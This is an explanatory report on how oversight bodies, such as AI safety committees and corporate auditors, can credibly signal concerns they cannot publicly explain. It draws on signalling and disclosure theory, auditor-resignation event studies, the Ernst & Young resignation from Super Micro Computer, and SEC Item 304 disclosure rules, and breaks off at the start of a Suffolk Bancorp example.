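# How safety oversight bodies can credibly signal concerns they cannot publicly explain

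## What it means to warn without giving reasons

An oversight body is a board, committee, safety team or outside reviewer whose job is to check how an organisation behaves. To do that job, it has to see things that outsiders do not, and it usually has to promise to keep them confidential. The promise is usually harmless, but it becomes a problem when the overseer finds a serious risk, fails to get it fixed from inside, and is not allowed to tell anyone outside what the risk is. The overseer can still act in ways that outsiders notice, such as resigning, refusing to sign a document or publishing a sentence that leaves out most of what the overseer knows. Economists call this a signal, meaning an act or statement from which others infer something that the sender knows but does not state.

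Suppose an AI company with a five-member safety committee is a few weeks from releasing a new model. In a closed session, the committee learns that the model helped a tester complete a step in making a pathogen, which earlier models had failed to do, and that the engineers' fix has not worked. The committee objects to releasing the model on schedule, but management overrules it. The members are not allowed to publish the test results. What can they do that a legislator, customer or journalist should take seriously?

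### What keeps an overseer quiet

That committee may face several restrictions at once. The company's methods for training and testing the model are trade secrets. If the company's lawyers advised on the release, legal privilege keeps their advice confidential unless the company waives it. A government agency may have supplied classified information for the tests. Publicly explaining which step the model solved would also help the people the committee is worried about. And each member has probably signed a contract with a confidentiality clause, and perhaps a promise not to disparage the company.

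These restrictions differ in who can lift them. The company can waive the trade secret, the privilege and the contract, but it has a reason not to. Only the government can declassify information. Nobody's permission makes dangerous information safe to share, because disclosure itself causes the harm. A law that freed staff from their confidentiality clauses would therefore leave this committee unable to describe the pathogen step, though it might let members say that they had found something.

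Whatever overseers do instead of explaining a concern has to be credible, and it should be legitimate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about its use of powerful AI, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the other side will uphold. Warnings need a slightly stricter test, because people can believe a warning without good grounds. A warning is credible to the extent that an outsider who cannot check it has good grounds to think the overseers would not have given it without a serious problem. It is legitimate if the overseer has the authority to give it, uses a channel that its duties leave open, and acts for the purpose for which it received access. An action can easily meet one of these standards without the other. For example, a leak of the full test results might convince everyone but break the law, while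 a dissent recorded in minutes that no outsider will read is legitimate but does not warn anyone.

### How far a warning should move a listener

The listener's problem has a standard solution in probability theory, Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds, before any signal arrives, that a serious problem exists. The posterior odds are the listener's odds after the signal arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the signal is when a serious problem exists as when one does not.

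Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of oversight committees face a serious problem, and that overseers resign in 30% of those cases and 2% of harmless ones. A resignation is then 15 times as likely when the problem is serious (a likelihood ratio of 15). Out of 1,000 committees, 50 face a serious problem and 15 of those see a resignation, as do 19 of the other 950. A resignation therefore raises the probability of a serious problem from 5% to 15 in 34, or about 44%.

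If overseers were a little quicker to quit, and resigned in 10% of harmless cases, the 19 false alarms (warnings given when there is no serious problem) would become 95. The likelihood ratio would drop to 3, and a resignation would raise the probability of a serious problem to only about 14%. Overseers in the serious cases would behave as before, but their warnings would lose most of their force because other overseers resign more often when little is wrong.

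Silence is also evidence, though usually weaker. In the first case, 70% of overseers with a serious problem stay, compared with 98% of those without one. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.71, so a listener who sees no resignation should lower their estimate of a serious problem from 5% to about 3.6%. This is very little reassurance, because 35 of the 50 serious problems are under committees from which nobody resigned.

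| Overseers resign in serious cases | Overseers resign in harmless cases | Probability of a serious problem after a resignation | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 44% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 10% | 14% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 1% | 61% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 2% | 61% | 2.1% |

In the last two rows, halving the false alarms and doubling the true ones strengthen a resignation as evidence of a serious problem by the same amount. Only doubling the true alarms makes silence much better evidence that nothing is seriously wrong, because a quiet committee is reassuring only if overseers are likely to speak up in serious cases.

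Listeners who read a resignation in the same way can still reach very different conclusions if they started with different estimates. One who thought the chance of a serious problem was 20% should move to 79%, while one who thought it was 1% should move only to 13%. They should at least agree on the direction. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out when one piece of evidence is more favourable than another for every listener who is not already certain, and the condition depends only on likelihood ratios. A signal that is equally probable in every state is neutral and should not change anyone's estimate. If members of the safety committee resign just as often over pay as over danger, and give no reasons in either case, their resignations are close to neutral.

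Two resignations would raise the probability from 5% to about 92% if the members decided independently, because their likelihood ratios would multiply (15 × 15). But members of one committee rarely decide independently. They have sat through the same meetings and perhaps quarrelled with the same chief executive, so the second resignation adds less than the multiplication suggests, and possibly nothing.

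The weak point in all of this is that nobody has counted how often members leave AI safety committees when nothing is wrong. Listeners who respond to a resignation therefore have to guess the most important figure.

### Why the cost of an act can make it believable

The common argument that a resignation must mean something because the person resigning gives up a lot is roughly half right. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains the other half with the example of an employer who can see how much education job applicants have but not how productive they are.

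In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, counting effort and time as well as money, and costs the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies up to the threshold is left with 2 − y*, and does not study if that is below 1. A more productive worker is left with 2 − y*/2, and studies if that is above 1. Both conditions hold for any threshold between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that the educated workers are the more productive ones, although their education taught them nothing useful.

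If education costs both groups the same, it no longer sorts them, because people who face the same wages and costs make the same choice. Even an expensive signal therefore sorts people only if it costs less for those who have the quality in question than for those who lack it.

For the safety committee, this means that resigning must do less harm overall to a member who has seen a serious danger than to one who has not. This is often the case, because both give up the fee and the seat, but the member who knows about the pathogen test also avoids a share of the blame if things go wrong, possibly legal liability, and the discomfort of having lent their name to the release. However, a member with a better job waiting loses little by resigning, whether or not they have seen a danger, and one who has come to loathe the chief executive may be glad to go. An outsider should find out about such circumstances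 before treating a large forgone fee as evidence of a serious concern.

In Spence's model, any education threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers equally well, and a higher one only makes the productive workers get more education. The same waste could arise with oversight. If the public has come to believe only overseers who wreck their careers, those with real concerns must wreck theirs, even where a milder act would have distinguished the serious cases just as well.

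Spence notes that people who are more prominent in their markets than job applicants can rely on a reputation for reliable signalling instead of signalling costs. A committee member can resign from a given company only once, but a standing reviewer that gives a verdict on every new model can build a record, and listeners can check its early verdicts against what happened later. Such checking is also essential in Spence's job market, because employers see how the workers they hire perform and revise the beliefs that set wages. When risks are secret, the public may never learn whether the committee was right, so a mistaken belief about what resignations mean can last a long time.

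### What words alone can carry

The committee could also just issue a statement, such as "We have serious concerns about this release." This takes a minute to write, and if confidentiality rules out any evidence, nobody can check it. Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that cheap talk can still convey some information to a rational listener. The sender divides the possible states of the world into ranges and reports, in effect, only which range the truth lies in.

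Suppose the risk can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the public responds with caution equal to the average risk in whatever range it hears about. The committee always wants a response 10 points stronger than the true risk. If it reported exact figures, it would be tempted to report 60 when the risk was 50, and the public, knowing that, would stop taking the figures at face value. But the committee can credibly report two broad ranges, "low" for anything under 30 and "high" for anything above. The public responds to "low" with 15 and to "high" with 65. At a risk of exactly 30, the committee wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between the two reports. It prefers the response to "low" when the risk is below 30 and the response to "high" when the risk is above 30, so it has no reason to misreport.

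With a gap of 10 points, the committee cannot credibly use a scheme of three ranges. Once the gap reaches 25 points, it cannot credibly use even two, and the public can learn nothing from its words. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that the listener does better the closer the two sides' preferences are, provided they use the most informative arrangement available to them.

A vague warning is not necessarily evasive, because an overseer whose statement cannot be verified may be unable to honestly convey anything more precise. If everyone expects an overseer to oppose every release, its warnings will have almost no effect, even when they are sincere. People will listen to even a brief warning from an overseer whose attitude to risk is known to be close to the public's. In 2023, OpenAI's board combined a short statement with drastic action when it dismissed the company's chief executive.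 It said he had not been consistently candid with the board, but did not say about what.

### When listeners hold silence against someone

So far, silence has been mildly good news. According to a well-known argument, silence should be terrible news when it comes from a different party, one that wants to look good.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may reveal as little as he likes but may not lie, since the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, the buyer can infer that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have claimed at least seven and got a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the statement, the seller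 does best to disclose everything. Economists call this unraveling, because the seller with the fullest box speaks first, then the one with the next fullest, until only a seller with an empty box has a reason to keep quiet. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to report.

The AI company in the example is in the same position as the apple seller. If everyone knows that it ran the pathogen test, that publishing the result would not in itself be a burden, and that it could not fake the result, then outsiders should treat a failure to publish as a bad result. The safety committee differs because it has no wish to make the model look good. When it is free to warn, its silence is modestly reassuring, as worked out above. When a gag makes it equally silent in serious and harmless cases, its silence gives the listener no information, so the listener's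 estimate should stay at 5%.

The argument against the silent seller makes the demanding assumption, which Milgrom spelled out, that the buyer can verify both the facts the seller reports and a claim such as "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption by making the number of facts the seller has random and impossible to check, but did not develop the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. Investors could press managers to disclose by assuming the worst when they stay silent. One reason this fails is that a manager may have no forecast, and investors cannot tell that manager from one who is hiding a bad forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information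 Endowment of Managers*, developed the point and found that disclosure is then partial, with managers releasing good news and withholding bad news.

The apples show how little doubt it takes. Let every number from 0 to 100 be equally likely, and let there be a chance q that the seller has never looked inside the box. Sellers who have looked, and found fewer than some number t, keep quiet. The cut-off solves

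q(50 − t) = (1 − q) × t²/200

which is Jung and Kwon's condition applied to this case. The buyer's estimate for a silent box is also t. With q at zero the cut-off is zero and everyone discloses. With q at only 10%, the cut-off is about 24, so the buyer values a silent box at 24 apples instead of none, and any seller with fewer than that hides among the ignorant. At 50% it is about 41. A one-in-ten chance of honest ignorance is enough to shelter roughly the worst quarter of informed sellers.

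Outsiders may likewise excuse an AI company's silence because perhaps nobody ran the test. Publishing that a committee reviews every model before release, on a known date and against a known list of tests, removes much of that excuse without revealing any result.

A further difficulty is that an overseer who is forbidden to speak looks the same from outside as one who has learned nothing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that Dye's setting and the older models in which disclosure costs money are special cases of one theory, in which each sender faces a disclosure cost that only the sender knows. A constant cost gives the older models, and a cost that is either zero or infinite gives Dye's. An infinite cost can represent a manager who has learned nothing, but it can equally represent an overseer who has learned something terrible and may not speak. A silent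 sender in this model cannot reveal the cost separately, but real overseers sometimes can. Saying "I know something and am not free to say what" is more useful than silence if listeners have a reason to believe it. A lawyer's noisy withdrawal, meaning a resignation with notice that the lawyer no longer stands behind certain documents, comes close to that message.

### Measuring how an audience reacts

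These models describe how a sensible audience would interpret a warning. Researchers often use share prices to study how real audiences interpret one, because investors risk money on their interpretations and daily prices are public. This method is called an event study, and *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) gives the standard steps.

The researcher first chooses the event, such as the announcement that an auditor has resigned, and an event window, the days over which to track the share price. The window normally includes the day after the announcement, in case the news came out after trading closed. The researcher then estimates how the share would have moved without the event. This is commonly done by fitting a straight line between the share's daily returns and the whole market's over an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the window. The abnormal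 return is the actual return minus the return this line predicts. If a share normally moves 1.2% for each 1% move in the market, and on the day of the announcement the market falls 1% and the share falls 5%, the abnormal return is about −3.8%.

A single fall of that size could have many causes, so researchers average over many events. MacKinlay illustrates the method with 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. He compares actual earnings with analysts' forecasts and classes 189 announcements as good news, 238 as bad and 173 as neither. If the announcements carry information, prices should rise after good news and fall after bad.

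Studying share prices works rather well for warnings without reasons, because prices reflect what investors infer as well as what is in the notice. But share prices reflect harm to a company's owners, and may hardly move in response to a danger that would fall mainly on strangers. If a company announces a resignation and poor earnings on the same morning, researchers cannot tell from the price which one alarmed investors. They also cannot tell from the abnormal return whether investors were right, so they have to check what later happened to the company. The method cannot be used for companies whose shares do not trade.

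The dates for such studies often come from Form 8-K, which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to report major events. Companies have four business days to file in most cases, according to the SEC's investor guide, *Form 8-K*, which calls the form a "current report", in contrast with annual and quarterly ones. *What's the Deal?*, a law firm's guide (Castillo and Alford, 2022), says the form lists the events that companies must report and the information required about each. Companies may also use it to report certain other events voluntarily.

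When an event is on the list, investors know that a report is due and when, so a missing report means either that the event did not happen or that the company broke a rule. They can infer little from a missing report about an event that is not on the list. The list includes the departures of auditors and directors, but the company files the report, so the first public account of an overseer's exit often comes from the company that the overseer was checking.

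## Auditors who resign and how share prices respond

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that checks a company's accounts before investors rely on them. Some auditors leave because of something they have found but cannot disclose, and their exits provide rare statistics on how people respond when an overseer leaves without saying why. *Modeling Market Reactions to Auditor Changes Using Variable Selection Algorithms* (Holowczak, Louton and colleagues, 2019) started with 6,942 auditor changes at publicly traded US companies between January 2001 and May 2018.

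### What an auditor knows and what it gives up

During an audit, the accounting firm reads contracts and bank records, tests whether reported sales took place, and asks managers to confirm in writing what it cannot check itself. It often knows more about the accounts afterward than anyone else outside the company, but it owes the client confidentiality, so it generally cannot publish what it has learned.

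An auditor that resigns loses the fee for that audit and probably for several later ones. By Spence's argument, investors can learn something from the lost fee only if resigning costs less overall for an auditor that has found a serious problem than for one that has not. This is usually the case, because signing false accounts can bring lawsuits from investors and damage its other clients' trust in the firm, which may be worth far more than one client's fee. An auditor that has found nothing wrong loses the same fee by resigning but has little risk of such losses to avoid.

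Investors sue when they lose money, whether or not the accounts were false. An auditor worried about lawsuits may therefore leave a company that is close to bankruptcy but has honest books. An auditor may also leave because the client pays too little. Investors have to allow for both possibilities before they read a resignation as a sign of fraud.

### Resigned, dismissed or eased out

Resigning is the auditor's decision, while dismissal is the company's and often has an ordinary reason. The company may want a lower fee or a firm that knows its industry better, or it may have a policy of changing auditors every few years. When its auditor leaves, a US-listed company must tell the SEC whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed.

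The company writes that report, and its choice of "dismissal" or "resignation" can mislead. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) describes a client that dismisses its auditor because it fears the auditor is about to resign, and an auditor that gives long notice of its resignation so that the client can find a replacement. The dismissal may be a much worse sign, but only the second exit is recorded as a resignation. If companies often relabel the worst resignations as dismissals, the average dismissal looks worse than it should and the average resignation looks milder, so researchers who compare the two will underestimate the difference.

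The stated reasons for an auditor's departure are seldom informative. The same paper quotes earlier work by Calderon and colleagues (2011), who found that US companies use stock phrases that reveal little about why the auditor left. In Britain, Dunn and colleagues (1999) found that very few auditors mentioned in their resignation letters any problem that shareholders ought to know about.

### A model of auditor switches

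When a company replaces its auditor, investors must infer what it hoped to gain. *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches* (Teoh, 1992) models this as a strategic problem. The simplified example below uses invented numbers to show how the dismissal threat and the market's reaction depend on each other.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 companies are sound and worth $100 a share, while the other 100 are in trouble and worth $60. Investors cannot tell them apart, so every share trades at $96. The auditors are about to publish critical opinions on 80 of the troubled companies and, out of excessive caution, on 80 of the sound ones. The managers of these 160 companies learn of the opinions in advance, and each can replace the auditor before publication at a cost of $1 a share.

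If every replacement auditor is accurate, a troubled company gains nothing by switching, because it would pay the $1 and still receive a critical opinion. The 80 sound companies switch because the new auditor will clear them. Investors who understand this infer that any company that switches is sound, and its price rises to $99.

If every replacement auditor is lenient enough to clear anyone, all 160 companies switch. Half of them are in trouble, so investors value a company that switches at $80 less the cost, and its price falls from $96 to $79. The announcement is the same in both cases, and investors read it as good or bad news depending on how strict they expect the new auditor to be.

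Investors' assumptions about companies that switch auditors also determine whether a manager can pressure the existing auditor. With a lenient replacement available, switching gets the company $79, whereas investors would value it at $60 if it alone accepted the critical opinion. The manager can therefore credibly threaten to dismiss the auditor, which gives an auditor that wants to keep the fee a reason to soften its opinion. If investors instead assumed that every company that switches is in trouble, switching would get the company only $59, and the threat would not be credible. Investors' suspicion thus protects the auditor's independence, but it also hurts sound companies that have a good reason to switch.

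Some of the evidence fits this logic. Holowczak and colleagues found that share prices did 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points better for each step up in auditor size, such as from a small firm to a mid-sized one. Investors may expect larger firms to be stricter, or think better of any company that a large firm is willing to take on.

A resignation is harder to explain innocently than a dismissal because the auditor chooses to leave. A sound company's wish to escape an over-cautious auditor can't explain it. A troubled company's search for a lenient auditor could explain it only if the company pushed the auditor out and the two agreed to call it a resignation.

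### What the event studies found

Wells and Loudder (1997) studied a sample of 86 from 1988 to 1991 and found that share prices fell when auditors resigned but not after auditor changes in general. Later researchers have used much larger samples and found less consistent results.

Lynch (2008) asked whether it matters if the company has a replacement ready. Some companies announce the old auditor's exit and the new auditor's hiring in a single Form 8-K. Others file one report when the auditor leaves and another, days or weeks later, when they find a successor. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* gives Lynch's figures for the day of the filing:

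| What the company announced | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| Old auditor gone and new one hired, in one filing | No significant change |
| Auditor gone, no successor named (all cases) | −2.28% |
| Auditor resigned, no successor named | −2.86% |
| Auditor declined to stand again, no successor named | −2.04% |
| Company dismissed the auditor, no successor named | −1.06% |

Share prices recovered only slightly when the company filed its second report. Among companies with no successor auditor, prices fell 1.8 percentage points more when the company reported a resignation than when it reported a dismissal. Having no successor seems to matter at least as much as whether the company reported a resignation or a dismissal, since investors marked down even the companies that said they had dismissed their auditor.

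Holowczak and colleagues found no sign that share prices respond worse to resignations than to other auditor changes. They measured abnormal returns from three trading days before the filing to three after, for the 1,133 auditor changes with the necessary data. After adjusting for factors such as reported weaknesses in internal controls, they found that returns were 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher at companies whose auditor resigned than at other companies that changed auditors. The margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, so the true difference could be zero or mildly negative. It is unlikely to be as large as the 1.8-point gap in Lynch's figures, although this sample mixes companies that had a successor ready with companies that did not. The adjustment may also hide part of the effect, because if auditors resign over weak controls, some of investors' negative reaction to the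 resignation is attributed to the controls.

Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, suspected that the few days around the filing were too short a period to capture the full price reaction. They found that prices start to fall 60 days before a resignation is announced and keep falling for at least 30 days after it.

*Market Reaction to Deteriorating Auditor-Client Relationships*, a conference paper that builds on Teoh's model, found that investors penalise companies whose auditors leave late in the audit cycle, especially between the end of the financial year and the annual report deadline, when a new auditor has little time to do the work. But prices rose when a company parted from its auditor soon after a critical audit opinion or an accounting misstatement that was already public. This rise disappeared if the company waited more than nine months.

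*Are Voluntary Auditor Changes Relevant for the Brazilian Market?*, by Monteiro de Andrade, Coutinho e Silva and Sancovschi, covers 80 voluntary auditor changes at 66 companies between 2012 and 2019. The average abnormal return was negative over windows of one, two and three days, but never statistically significant. Brazilian companies generally have to change auditors every five years, so investors are used to auditors leaving. In 34 of the 80 cases, the company gave no reason or a vague one such as "business circumstances".

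The Brazilian study pools resignations with dismissals, so it provides little evidence about resignations in particular. It suggests, though, that an overseer's exit attracts less notice where exits are routine. Fixed terms for members of an AI safety committee might have a similar effect. A member with a real concern could leave at the end of the term, and outsiders would see nothing unusual.

### Why the results conflict

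Small samples explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a company's three-day abnormal return typically varies by about 7 percentage points for reasons unrelated to its auditor. The average over 80 companies then has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and an effect smaller than roughly 1.5 points is hard to tell from zero. If a quarter of the 80 auditors had resigned, each resignation had lowered the company's share price by 2.86%, and the other auditor changes had had no effect, the average fall would be 0.7%. A study of that size would probably report no reaction, even though investors had reacted strongly to the resignations.

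Longer windows catch news that leaks out early, but they are much less precise. Random price movements over 90 days add up to more than five times their size over three days, and other news about the company arrives in the meantime. The slide that Choi and colleagues found has at least two possible explanations. Investors may have sensed trouble between the company and its auditor before the announcement. Or the business may already have been failing, causing both the falling price and the resignation. In that case, investors would have learned little from the resignation itself.

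The Brazilian cases show how hard it is to separate the effect of an auditor's exit from that of a company's other troubles. On the day OGX announced a new auditor, its shares fell 11.6% more than the market model predicted, but its previous audit report had already warned that the company might not survive. Fibria changed auditors because one accounting firm had absorbed another, which should have told investors almost nothing, yet its shares rose 7.2% on the same measure.

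An auditor's resignation also harms the company directly. A company without an auditor cannot publish audited accounts, and may then breach its loan agreements or lose its stock exchange listing. Its shares would fall for that reason even if investors learned nothing new about its books. This could account for a good part of the fall that Lynch found at companies with no successor. The event studies measure the effect of this harm together with the effect of what investors infer from the resignation, and only the second shows whether investors took the resignation as a warning.

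### Whether the warnings were right

To estimate the likelihood ratio for an auditor's resignation, researchers would need to know how often auditors resign from companies whose accounts later prove false and how often they resign from companies whose accounts are accurate.

*Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* compares auditor changes with two scores calculated from the company's accounts for the previous year. One estimates how likely it is that managers manipulated the figures, and the other estimates how likely the company is to go bankrupt. Auditor changes were linked to worse scores on either measure only when the auditor had reportedly resigned and the company had not named a successor.

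This supports the idea that auditors tend to resign from companies with something wrong, and that the worst sign is a resignation with no known successor. But the scores come from published accounts, so investors could have calculated them before the auditor left. They are also estimates of risk, and a company can have a bad score without ever restating its accounts or going bankrupt. The finding therefore does not show how many of these resignations were false alarms, or how much the auditor's private knowledge added to what was already public.

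### Ernst & Young and Super Micro Computer

Ernst & Young (EY) resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, in October 2024. EY was partway through its first audit of the company, for the year that had ended on 30 June.

In late July, EY had raised concerns about governance, transparency and internal controls with the board's audit committee. The board appointed a special committee to investigate. In August, the company missed the deadline for its annual report (Fortune, 2024). That month, the short seller Hindenburg Research, which profits when a share price falls, published a damaging report on the company's accounting. The US Department of Justice was also investigating.

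According to TipRanks, which reproduced Super Micro's filing, EY received further information through the special committee's review. EY told the committee that this information raised questions about the company's commitment to integrity and ethical values, and about whether the board could oversee the company independently of its chief executive, Charles Liang. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* quotes the resignation letter, in which EY wrote that it could no longer "rely on management's and the Audit Committee's representations" and was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management".

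This is far blunter than most auditors' letters. It tells investors whose word EY had stopped trusting, but not what EY had learned, such as a transaction, an amount or a false figure. An AI safety committee might be able to do something similar by saying that it no longer relies on management's account of safety tests, without describing any result.

The company's shares fell by 33% when it disclosed the resignation on 30 October, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. That is more than ten times the average fall in Lynch's study for a resignation with no successor. The strong wording probably contributed, and investors already had reason to be suspicious because the company had settled SEC accounting charges for $17.5 million in 2020. It also risked losing its Nasdaq listing if it could not produce audited accounts,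 so part of the fall reflects the practical consequences of having no auditor.

Super Micro said at the time that it did not expect to restate its accounts, though the special committee had not finished its work (Bloomberg Tax, *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review*, 2024). By 13 November, the shares were 82% below their March peak (Bloomberg, 2024). On 18 November, the company announced that it had hired the accounting firm BDO USA, and it submitted a plan to Nasdaq to catch up on its filings.

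In early December, the special committee reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct and no substantial concerns about the integrity of senior management or the audit committee. The shares rose more than 30% (NBC Philadelphia, *Super Micro Computer pops 30%*). But the review found lapses, including a consulting arrangement with a former chief financial officer that nobody had told EY about (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*). The committee recommended that the company replace its chief financial officer, which it did in October 2026.

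In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, senior vice president and board member, and two other people associated with the company. They allege that the three conspired to smuggle $2.5 billion of servers containing export-controlled Nvidia chips into China. The alleged scheme included setting up thousands of dummy servers so that inspectors would not notice the real ones were gone. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which describes itself as a victim.

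The timing of the alleged smuggling matters for judging both EY and the review that disputed its conclusions. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, prosecutors say the operation was fully under way about five months after Liaw rejoined the board in December 2023. That is around two months before EY raised its concerns. The alleged smuggling was still going on when the special committee reviewed export controls, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the rules.

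A second investigation, led by independent directors, ended in August 2026. Supermicro (2026) said the investigators found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme or that its published accounts were unreliable. The company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. By then, the SEC and a federal grand jury had demanded documents from the company, and questions about its exports have continued since. In November, *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal* (Duprey, 2026) reported that investigators were asking how its hardware had reached China.

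Whether EY was right depends on how its resignation is interpreted. EY's complaint was that it could not rely on what management and the audit committee told it. The undisclosed consulting arrangement lends that complaint modest support. If the charges against Liaw are proved, they would also support EY's doubts about the company's integrity and its board's oversight, because a board member would have been running a large criminal scheme during EY's audit. Investors who took the resignation to mean that the accounts were false have so far had little support, since neither of the company's investigations found that they were.

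Even a conviction would not show that EY knew about the servers. EY may have resigned over something unrelated that has never become public, and confidentiality prevents it from saying so. The December 2024 rally looks harder to justify than the October fall. Investors took comfort from a review led by a director, although EY had just questioned whether the board could act independently, and the review had looked at only a small number of exports.

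## Company filings about disagreements with auditors

EY used almost the exact words of a US disclosure rule when it wrote that it could no longer rely on what Super Micro's management told it. If an auditor tells a company something like this and then leaves, the company must disclose it publicly. EY's wording therefore left Super Micro little room to present the departure as routine.

The rule requires a company to state in a filing whether it disagreed with a departing auditor or director. It sets in advance what triggers the report, what the report covers and when it is due.

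### What the company has to report

The SEC has required these reports since 1971, according to *Auditor-Client Disagreements, Auditor Resignations, And Audit Fees Charged By Successor Auditors* (Lei, Zhou and Wang, 2020). Item 4.01 of Form 8-K now requires a company to report an auditor's exit, and Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's rules on the content of filings, lists what the company must disclose about it.

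A company must file within four business days if its auditor resigns, declines to stand for re-appointment or is dismissed. Thomson Reuters (2015) explains that the duty also covers the auditor of a significant subsidiary if the main auditor expects to rely on its work. The rules do not define when a resignation happens, and some companies count from the day the board accepts it. Under the SEC's guidance on departing directors, the closest available, the period starts when the company receives notice. Counting from acceptance would let a board delay the filing by putting off its decision.

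The company must say which of the three kinds of exit took place. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a checklist from the law firm Cooley, warns against vague phrases such as "parted ways". The company also reports whether its audit committee or board approved the change, and whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports on the accounts was critical or expressed doubt about the company's survival.

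The company must then say whether it had any disagreements with the auditor over accounting principles or practices, disclosure in the accounts, or the scope or procedure of the audit. A disagreement counts only if it was serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had it not been settled to the auditor's satisfaction. Disagreements between junior staff don't count, because the dispute must be between the people responsible for the accounts and those responsible for the audit report. The requirement covers the last two full financial years and the time from then until the auditor leaves, so a company may have to disclose a dispute that was settled to the auditor's satisfaction a year earlier. The company must describe the dispute and say whether it has allowed the old auditor to discuss it with the new one.

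Auditors also raise problems that never become arguments, because management simply accepts them or ignores them. Item 304 covers these as "reportable events". One has occurred if the auditor has told the company any of the following:

- The company lacks adequate internal controls.
- The auditor can't rely on what management tells it, or does not want its name connected with management's accounts.
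- The auditor needs to expand the audit significantly.
- The auditor has found information that materially affects the reliability of earlier accounts or audit reports.

An auditor's spoken advice is enough to require disclosure, so management cannot avoid disclosure by keeping the advice off paper. In guidance on Item 304, SEC (2011) staff added that a "material weakness" in controls must always be disclosed, even if the company has since fixed it. A material weakness is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed. A lesser "significant deficiency" does not require disclosure by itself.

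Under the same guidance, a company that had no disagreements must say so, but it need not mention reportable events if there were none. A company that hides a disagreement therefore has to make a false statement to the SEC. When a filing doesn't mention reportable events, an investor has to trust that the company understood the rule and obeyed it.

The largest gap in the rule is that the company does not have to say why the auditor left, and Thomson Reuters notes that companies often omit the reasons. The exception is that a company must disclose when its auditor left because the audit regulator revoked the auditor's registration. A filing can therefore comply fully by reporting that the company dismissed its auditor, the audit committee approved, and there were no disagreements.

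### The auditor's letter

Because the company writes the filing, the rule lets the auditor reply. According to Perkins Coie's *Auditors*, another law firm's guide, the company must give the former auditor a copy of its statements no later than the day it files them and ask for a letter to the SEC saying whether the auditor agrees. The letter must specify any points of disagreement. The company files the letter publicly, either with the original report or in an amendment within ten business days, and within two days of receiving it. If the auditor refuses to write a letter, the company should disclose the refusal, according to staff guidance from the SEC (2008).

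Suppose a company dismisses its auditor after a dispute over sales that the company booked too early. Without the auditor's letter, the company could report that there were no disagreements, and the auditor's duty of confidentiality would probably keep it from objecting. Because of the letter, the company has to expect the auditor to contradict a false report publicly, under its own name, within about two weeks. A report of no disagreements is therefore more credible, since a well-informed party has checked it.

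A threat like this can work without anyone carrying it out. Companies usually show the auditor a draft and settle any objections before filing, so we should expect letters in which the auditor agrees even if the rule is working well. Those letters do not show how often companies changed the draft before filing it.

In the letter, though, the auditor comments only on the company's statements, so if the company gives no reason for the exit, the auditor has none to dispute. The two sides can also agree on a draft in advance, with wording that is accurate but tells investors very little, and both may want that. Lei and colleagues cite an argument by DeFond and Jiambalvo (1993) that managers keep disagreements quiet to protect the company, while auditors do so because a reputation for reporting them could put off future clients. The letter deters a false filing only if the auditor is willing to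 disagree publicly with a former client.

The SEC could also detect companies that failed to report a change of auditor, because the American accounting profession's own rules required auditors to notify the SEC separately when they parted from a client. *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants* (Stachnik, 2003), an internal review by the SEC's inspector general, examined a list of 75 companies whose auditors had sent such notices and found that 19 did not appear to have filed their own reports. SEC staff tried and failed to get reports from 16 of these, then closed the cases, on average 82 days after receiving the auditor's notice. Most of the 19 were small companies with few assets or little trading in their shares, so few investors would have suffered, but the cases show that a reporting requirement still has to be enforced.

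### Suffolk Bancorp's filing

Suffolk Bancorp, a bank holding company on Long Island, filed a more informative report than most. On 19 January 2012, its audit committee replaced Grant Thornton, the company's auditor for about ten years, with BDO USA for the audit of its 2011 accounts. The company reported the change on Form 8-K on 25 January, the last day allowed.

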